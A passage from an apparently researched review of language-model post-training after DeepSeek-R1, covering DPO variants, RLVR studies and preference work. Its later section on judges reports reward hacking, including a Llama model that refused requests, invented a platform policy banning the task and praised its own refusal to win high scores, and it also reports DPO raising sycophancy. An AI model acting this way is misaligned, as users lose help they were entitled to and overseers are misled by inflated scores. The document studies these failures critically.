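ORPO had the highest average of the 20, but no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li compares this with a 2018 study that found most variants of generative adversarial networks, an older method for generating images, did no better than the original.

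The result is weaker than it sounds. Li says that the experiment could reliably detect a gain of one percentage point, but ORPO's four-point gain missed the threshold, so smaller real gains could have gone unnoticed. Li also used each method's published default settings, which may suit some methods better than others. The ranking also changed with model size. In a separate comparison of five methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%. All of these scores come from mathematics problems, while most of the losses were designed for human preferences.

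*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at T-Tech, 2025) addresses two of these weaknesses. The researchers tuned each method separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates, and tested the models on summaries and open-ended instructions. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The main remaining difference was between losses that compare two answers, as DPO does, and losses that score each answer separately.

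Gorbatovski and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2025, and Li's followed in March 2026, so neither can have started the shift. *PORT* had already reported that DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, while IPO, KTO and ORPO scored between 54.6% and 56.4% even after extensive tuning. Researchers could therefore have known by mid-2024, before o1, that some popular alternatives to DPO were no better. At the start of 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the field had settled debates such as DPO against PPO and was now "just making the best practices better". This is one researcher's view of his own field, and he does not give it as a reason for changing topic. Ai2 also kept DPO in its recipes.

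But falling returns might not have stopped people from publishing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* found that different losses did best on different benchmarks. For example, DPO was strong at following precise instructions, while IPO and CPO did well on difficult mathematics and science questions. With enough benchmarks, researchers could usually find one where their new loss beat the others.

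GRPO also did not offer an obvious escape for people who wanted better results on preferences. Spangher and colleagues ran more than 3,500 training runs with 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using summaries and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO was among the best methods, but so were DPO, IPO and REINFORCE, a much older reinforcement learning algorithm. (Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, which may have helped it.)

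In Li's main comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, the math task used for training, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. But on the harder MATH benchmark, which was not used for training, all five methods Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. A researcher using DPO could expect to gain more by switching to GRPO than by trying another DPO loss, at least on the task used for training.

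### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. A company's result could give researchers a reason to try reinforcement learning, and they could learn the method from R1's description and run it on four GPUs with small open models. Disappointment with new loss functions could make the same researchers more willing to leave preference optimization. But the costs, the clarity of mathematics tests and the gains from new loss functions changed gradually or hardly at all around January 2025. Only R1's release was sudden, so it is the best candidate to explain the timing. The slower changes may explain why so many groups were ready to respond.

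It is unclear whether R1 drew researchers more because a company had succeeded or because it gave them a recipe they could use. Work begun between the releases of o1 and R1 could help separate these explanations. Submissions to ICML closed at the end of January 2025, too soon after R1 for most groups to have run a project in response. If many more of these submissions than a year earlier had trained models on checkable answers, that would suggest that researchers were following OpenAI's result before they had a recipe. Dates in public code repositories could help establish when projects began. Researchers' responses to later announcements could also be compared. If university researchers also rush to topics on which a company has published results but no method, openness matters less than it seemed to in R1's case.

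If cost had been holding researchers back, groups with few GPUs should have turned to reinforcement learning later than well-equipped ones, or imitated R1 instead. Cost was probably not the obstacle if both kinds of group moved at the same time and in the same way.

Researchers may have moved because checkable answers give clear results or because companies influenced them. One could test this by watching what academics do when companies apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing or advice, which need a trained model to judge the answers. Researchers who wanted clear results would mostly stay with mathematics and code, while those who follow companies would move to the new tasks.

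If researchers left because of diminishing returns, the number of papers on new preference losses should have begun to decline before R1, and perhaps before o1. Researchers who designed those losses should also have left sooner than those studying other questions about preferences, such as what to do when users disagree. SimPO's designers moved within a year and Jaques's group stayed with personal preferences, which fits this pattern. Lin and his co-authors don't fit it because they kept publishing new preference methods.

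## What did academic work on verifiable rewards find?

The replications of early 2025 showed that R1's method worked outside DeepSeek. Other researchers soon examined what the method was doing, and several of their findings were less favorable than the companies' reports. The researchers disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities, whether the reward has to be correct, how much of the measured improvement was real, and whether GRPO's formula contained a mistake.

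### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

DeepSeek argued that R1-Zero had developed new strategies, but in its earlier *DeepSeekMath* experiment, GRPO had not increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once. That result covered one model and two mathematics tests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University checked whether the result held more widely.

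They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@50 is over 99%. If training raises the first problem to 80% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@50 falls to 50%. The trained model does better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

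Yue and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained, including SimpleRL-Zoo's Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar results. In one of the team's own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

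A base model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so the team read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. Unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model however many attempts each had, presumably because it had learned solutions from a stronger teacher.

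Yue and colleagues also claimed, with weaker evidence, that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained one. To show that the base model would probably have written the trained model's answers, they calculated the probability it assigned to those answers, but only for two AIME problems.

One reply, from NVIDIA researchers, was that the training runs had been too short. They supported it with ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA carries out such prolonged training. The team started from a small Qwen model distilled from R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. A small penalty kept the model near a reference copy, and the team replaced that copy with a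 more recent one when progress stalled. Average single-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 14 in programming. Such scores do not show whether the model could solve problems that its starting model could not.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) gave ProRL and three other trained models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, with room for long answers. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the model it started from.

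| Trained model | Parameters | Difference at 1 attempt | Difference at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Both smaller models fell behind by a statistically significant margin, so prolonged training did not remove the crossover for ProRL. The crossover is not universal, however, because the two larger models did not fall significantly behind. Yang also used a different set of 1,000 problems to retest the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves crossed, but only one showed both a significant early lead and a significant later deficit, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because a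 test with 1,000 problems often misses small crossovers.

Yang attributes the crossovers to 2–3% of problems. The starting model could sometimes solve these, but the trained model had converged on one wrong answer, which caused the deficit at large k across the trained models. Many equally hard problems became several times easier. Two AIME problems show both outcomes. ProRL's starting model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

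Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that more training on problems a model already solves some of the time can make its answers less varied. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the MATH problems, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

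They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolved. When the team updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The total number of solved problems can therefore fall even as the model solves new ones, though the base model may already have had a very small chance of solving those despite failing 256 times.

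Other studies are similarly divided. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one after RLVR training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine into longer solutions. This is plausible. If a solution needs ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole solution from about 0.6% to about 60%. Whether to call that a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

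RLVR reliably improves a model's first attempt, but small models trained with it often fail on a few problems that the base model could solve with enough tries. Yue and colleagues, Yang, and Chen and colleagues all used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence of what companies achieve with much larger models and longer training.

### Does the reward have to be right?

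If RLVR mostly strengthens what a model can already do, even a poor reward might be enough to improve it. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Lambert co-wrote, by training Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards given at random, for the answer's format alone, or for matching deliberately wrong answer keys. Training on wrong answers raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by as much as 24 points, to within about five points of the score after training on correct answers. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training drew out reasoning habits Qwen had acquired before reinforcement learning.

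Random rewards can improve a model even though they carry no information about which answer is right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to GRPO's clipping, which can change how varied a model's answers are even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. Its experiments replaced each problem with meaningless random tokens and gave random rewards. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens. This contrast appeared in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so at least the sensitivity to the prompt is not unique to Qwen.

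Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the result for wrong answers. They checked 20 supposedly wrong answers from the answer key that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked a correct answer wrong because it was written in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro, an automatic checker and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with answers they had good reason to consider wrong.

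After training on this cleaned set of errors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, 10 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers came from Qwen, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make, and its average reward was much higher than with correct answers.

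This rebuts the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, but it does not explain why the model trained on wrong answers still beat the base model on the first attempt, as did the one that learned only the format. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as answers, which left the model worse than before training. This does not test coin-toss rewards, because a random number between 1 and 1,000 almost never matches the model's answer, while a coin toss rewards half of all answers.

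Zhu and Kang also studied ordinary human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

The title of another 2026 paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, seems to contradict this. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and the company Handshake AI, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions. These answers cannot be checked against a key, so a language model judged each one against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The researchers trained models with different judges and had three leading models grade the results.

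Training with the best judge did not always produce the best model. On a set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three final graders. With Gemma as the judge throughout, scores averaged one point lower than with the best judge tested in each setting.

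One weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting score, and an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers also got worse. Nobody trained a model with the three expensive graders, so the experiment does not show that cheap judges work as well for training. The final scores also come from language models, which may share the cheap judges' biases.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang trained on answers that were always wrong, while Plesner and colleagues compared judges that were mostly right. Zhu and Kang also found smaller losses at lower error rates, about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate.

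Random verifier errors mostly weaken the training signal. If a verifier rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct answers still earn more. The gap equals 1 minus the two error rates, and learning fails when it reaches zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, so the size of the gap does not predict how much error a particular model can tolerate.

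Verifier errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In an experiment on simple arithmetic tasks, a verifier that also rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Ordinary answer checkers for mathematics more often reject correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and fixing these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Rule-based rewards take little compute and are usually good enough to learn from, but they are not the exact measure of correctness that some early RLVR papers assumed.

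### How much of the gain was real?

The gains from random rewards raised a suspicion that Qwen's training data had included some of the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this kind of training shifts Qwen2.5 away from general reasoning and towards retrieving memorized answers. If so, higher scores would reflect better recall of leaked test problems.

The defence is difficult for outsiders to verify. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training problems were clean because none of the datasets is listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math. That rules out a known overlap, but copies of the problems could still have reached the model through web pages or other datasets. Zhu and Kang took a safer precaution by including AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, both released after the last update to Qwen2.5-Math's weights.

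Test settings can also produce much of an apparent gain. Evaluators limit the length of each answer and usually count an unfinished answer as wrong. Yang varied this limit for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, and for the distilled Qwen model it started from.

| Limit on each answer | DeepScaleR's lead on the first attempt | Starting model's unfinished answers | DeepScaleR's unfinished answers |
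|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 19.1 points | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| 16,000 tokens | 8.3 points | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| 32,000 tokens | 7.6 points | 5.6% | 0.4% |

More than half of the 19-point lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. Shorter answers are useful in themselves, but a reader would easily mistake the whole lead for better mathematics. A low token limit can also favor the starting model. On programming tests, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens but fell below it with a limit of 2,000.

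Some of the gain remained. Half of the problems in this comparison came from DeepScaleR's own training data, but the lead was also 7.6 points on the 1,060 competition problems, from which Yang had removed any overlap with that data. Yang did not check for overlap with the original Qwen training data, which might contain some of the older competition problems.

Formatting creates a similar difficulty. *Scaling Up RL* reports a 54.8-point gain on logic puzzles, by far its largest. The starting model failed even easy arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box instead of inside the tags the checker required, so some of the gain came from learning where to write the answer. Weak unit tests can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study in which training rewards rose by 8.4 points more with flawed tests, while accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

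### The length bias in GRPO

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's formula could itself lengthen answers. The growing length of R1-Zero's answers was therefore not necessarily a sign that the model had learned to think for longer.

GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. The formula therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token. It also favours short correct answers, whose tokens get a larger positive push. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, this bias can make answers longer without making them better.

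The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, stops dividing by each answer's length, so tokens with the same advantage get the same weight. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very hard and very easy problems less influence. If p is the share of correct answers in the group, their total weight becomes p(1 − p) instead of √(p(1 − p)). A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts then gets about 44% of the weight of a problem it solves half the time, compared with about 66% under GRPO.

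*DAPO* also criticized GRPO for dividing by answer length, but raised a different concern, that GRPO learned too little from good long answers and punished bad long ones too lightly. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long answers more weight than they have in GRPO.

The bias follows from the formula, but its effect on accuracy seems modest. In Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert wished that the *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO papers had compared final performance more thoroughly. He also warned that many small gains from new reinforcement learning algorithms come from better settings. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, by measuring the gap between each trained model's success rate with one attempt and its base model's success rate with 256. On problems like those in the training set, the gap ranged only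 from 42.6 to 43.9 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with 50% wrong answers, neither Dr. GRPO nor four other methods consistently beat the original GRPO, though those experiments tested the effect of bad data rather than length.

Dr. GRPO is more valuable for correcting how researchers interpret R1-Zero than for achieving much higher scores. Longer answers may reflect more careful reasoning, but researchers cannot assume this when the training formula favours long incorrect answers.

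### Companies' claims, tested on companies' models

University researchers took this topic from frontier labs, and much of their work would make little sense without R1. But they also gave reasons to doubt that R1-Zero's strategies were new and that its longer answers meant better thinking, and they found faults in rewards that had seemed exact. Companies contributed to this criticism too. Ximing Lu, Mingjie Liu, Yi Dong and Yejin Choi worked on both NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* and *The Invisible Leash?*, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities was not simply between universities and industry.

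The critics' dependence on a few open models is harder to avoid. Yue and colleagues mostly tested Qwen models. Chen and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen models, as did Zhu and Kang in their mathematics experiments. ProRL and DeepScaleR also descend from Qwen. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because a peculiarity in how Alibaba trained Qwen could affect all of them. *Spurious Rewards* showed that a method that worked on Qwen often failed on other models.

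Researchers can reduce the problem by testing more model families, as SimpleRL-Zoo did, but several companies' models may share undisclosed training data. Ai2's OLMo models are more useful because their training data is public, so researchers can check what a model had seen before reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used OLMo 2.

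## Did work on human preferences stop?

No, companies kept training models on preferences after R1, usually in a smaller stage than before, and some academics kept studying preferences. But language models often made the judgments that people used to make. Researchers also began using these judgments to apply reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key.

### Preference stages after R1

DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the very end of R1's training. The rewards came from two learned models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, using these rewards for longer risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted.

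DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that did not require long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness reward covered only the final answer, while the safety reward also covered the reasoning.

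Ai2 gave preference optimization a larger role. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how much each stage of Tülu 3's recipe contributed to a reasoning model. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter version. Ai2 later extended the RLVR stage from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
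| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved mathematics and programming scores more than the first 750 steps of RLVR did. It also raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but the longer RLVR run erased that gain. Ai2 found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, which was a practical reason to keep DPO. *Olmo 3* describes DPO as contrastive learning. Although the method was designed to capture people's preferences, Ai2 used it largely to improve the model's abilities, including mathematics and programming, by training on the difference between stronger and weaker answers.

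Leading companies mostly dropped DPO. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects conversation between Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague, Timbers says that nearly everyone except Ai2 abandoned it after R1 and moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. Lambert suggests that DPO is most useful for correcting the small flaws left when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from other companies' models. A company that generates this data with its own models has less to gain from DPO.

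*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarizes the main stages of several newer recipes. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra first train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. A general model then writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. None of these summaries lists a separate stage for DPO or RLHF.

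NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is an exception. Timbers says that its developers ran three rounds of RLVR and one of reinforcement learning on software engineering, then finished with RLHF and saw "pretty massive gains" from it. He gives no figures, but the example shows that at least one large company still found RLHF worthwhile in 2026. He suspects that other companies dropped such stages partly because of fashion, without thorough tests. Lambert guesses that other companies still use some human preference data, though a much larger share now comes from models. He also warns that companies choose what to describe, so a stage missing from a report may still have taken place.

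### Character training

In February 2025, five weeks after R1's release, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Character training* that companies' post-training differed greatly from what academic papers described. His main example was character training, which shapes the manner of a model's answers, such as how curious or warm they seem, more than their content. He wrote that almost no academic literature existed on it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made ChatGPT much more cheerful and talkative but documented almost none of the change, which Lambert considered the biggest shift in personality he had seen between versions of a model.

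Anthropic had disclosed in June 2024 that it used character training. Willison (2024), in *Claude's Character*, quotes the company's statement that Claude 3 was the first model to receive it. Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character at Anthropic, later outlined the method in an interview that Lambert cites. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model invents questions for which a trait matters, writes several answers to each, and ranks them by how well they express the trait. This closely resembles preference optimization, except that it uses the model's rankings instead of human preference data. Researchers still check closely how each trait changes the model's behavior.

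Companies had a commercial reason to care about their models' character. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying customers within about a day, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*.

DeepSeek described R1's preference stage in the same paper as R1-Zero, so secrecy cannot explain why the replications concentrated on mathematics. The recipes therefore support only part of the idea that academics followed only what companies published, and so left preferences while companies kept investing in them.

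Character training fits the idea better because companies used it heavily and published little about it. But academics leaving preferences for RLVR cannot have caused the gap Lambert described, since few could have switched in five weeks. The gap already existed during the surge in preference research, when many academics were comparing loss functions on public datasets. Anthropic's announcement had not led them to study character training, perhaps because it included no data, code or benchmark score to beat.

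Lambert was unusually well placed to compare academia and industry because he led post-training at Ai2 and followed companies' work closely. However, he was judging companies' private work from outside, and he had an interest in the outcome because he had written a book on RLHF and wanted more people to study the subject. Nobody has published figures on how much companies spent on preference work before and after R1.

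Lambert then helped start the academic work he had called for by co-authoring *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025), which released what it describes as the first open implementation of character training. The researchers trained three open models to adopt each of 11 personas, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) explains that the first stage used DPO. A stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote the preferred answers after reading a description of the persona, and the original model wrote the rejected answers without seeing the description. In the second stage, the model learned from its own reflections on its character.

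The team trained a classifier to guess which of the 11 personas had produced an answer. Character training made the personas easier to recognize and harder for users to break than describing them in the prompt or directly adjusting the network's internal activity did. Scores on common benchmarks barely changed. The project shows that a small academic team could study the subject with DPO, although Lambert complained that "the zeitgeist of RL and reasoning is hard to pull people out of."

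### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

GRPO needs only a score for each answer, so it can train a model to write stories or give advice if those answers can be scored. Researchers increasingly used language models as judges and gave them rubrics, as Plesner and colleagues did. With a rubric for a letter of complaint, the judge might check whether the letter states the problem, requests a remedy and stays polite. Each of these criteria is easier to judge than the letter's overall quality.

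Having people write rubrics for large datasets is expensive. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to use that rubric to choose between two answers. The researchers, from five American universities, started both models from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

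An existing preference dataset recorded which answer in each pair was better, so the team could check the judge's choice automatically. The judge received a reward when its choice matched the dataset, and the rubric writer received one when its rubric led the judge to a matching choice. The team used GRPO to train the two models in turn, because training both at once was unstable. The method raised average scores on tests of reward models by 4.7%.

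The finished judge could label pairs for DPO or provide rewards for reinforcement learning. For DPO, Xu and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge chose the same answer when they reversed the order of the two answers. Recorded preferences thus served as the correct answers in a form of RLVR. A group could use the new algorithm this way and keep its old datasets. Xu and colleagues, for example, took some of their first-stage data from UltraFeedback.

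Preferences can also guide a model's reasoning. Liu, Guo and colleagues at Nankai University in China (*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn each preference pair into a checklist of what the better answer had taken into account, such as the user's constraints. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen judge scored the model's reasoning against the checklist. Good reasoning usually accompanies good answers, so the team rewarded only the part of the checklist score that the answer's own score did not predict. Across five models, the method's win rate against DAPO without the checklist was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, so the results depend on how reliable its judgments are.

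### Models that learned to deceive their judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Yale University, gives good reason to doubt such judgments. The study tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a better source of rewards than one that scores immediately. Human ratings of every answer would have been impractical, so the researchers measured both kinds of judge against a gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct.

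The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 examples from Tülu 3's preference data, and the team used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges were trained to predict only the score. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO using rewards for scores close to the gold-standard judge's. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training other models, and the gold-standard judge assessed those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

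Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it. The decline also occurred with a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, even though the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold standard from 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

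Reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. The gold-standard judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got its high scores by refusing requests and praising its own refusals. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, it refused and claimed that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found that it used this strategy consistently.

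The gold-standard judge gave these useless answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn of the trick. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The study's Qwen models did worse on this benchmark, so the trick's success may depend on the model being trained.

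Liu and colleagues describe reasoning judges as more effective at producing models that satisfy the gold standard. That is true within their experiment, but the Llama model's answers were of no use to the person asking. Models trained with non-reasoning judges gave answers that fooled only the judge used in training, while the model trained with the reasoning judge gave answers that also fooled stronger judges. The second failure is harder to notice because a researcher who checked only benchmark scores would have reported a success.

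Accuracy on a fixed test also failed to predict how a judge would perform in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the Llama result agreed with the gold standard slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge (0.86 versus 0.88). Training pushes a model toward answers that the judge misjudges, and a fixed test contains few of them. The gain Xu and colleagues reported on reward-model benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that their judge would withstand long training, although they also report better results from models trained with it.

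These experiments required far more computing power than a small DPO project. A run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, 32 to train the model and 32 to run the judge. That is roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, more than 100 times what Zephyr's DPO run used. Few university groups could afford many such runs without a company partner.

### What remained to be learned about preferences

Blank, Ying and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia showed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) that even a widely used DPO recipe could have unintended effects. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with phrases such as "That's wrong!" The model gave up its correct answer 12%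 of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. RLVR left the rate about the same.

The training data contained no obvious examples of this behavior. About half of the pairs came from Delta Learning, with a large Qwen3 model writing the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the pairs is

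log(p₁(y) / p₂(y))

where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to an answer y. DPO can therefore reinforce anything the first model does more often than the second, including habits that no single pair makes visible.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. The model trained on the original Delta Learning pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the small model's answers were the preferred ones. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger teachers tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation alone cannot fully separate the effects of capability and sycophancy.

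Six other preference losses, including IPO, ORPO and SimPO, made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread across the dataset. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, whose answers came from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. For this problem, the choice of models that supplied the answers mattered more than the choice of preference loss, which had been the subject of many papers in 2024.

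Like Peter Chen, Lin and their colleagues in their ICML 2026 paper, other researchers asked what a model should do when good aims conflict. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured the conflict between being informative and being kind. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing."

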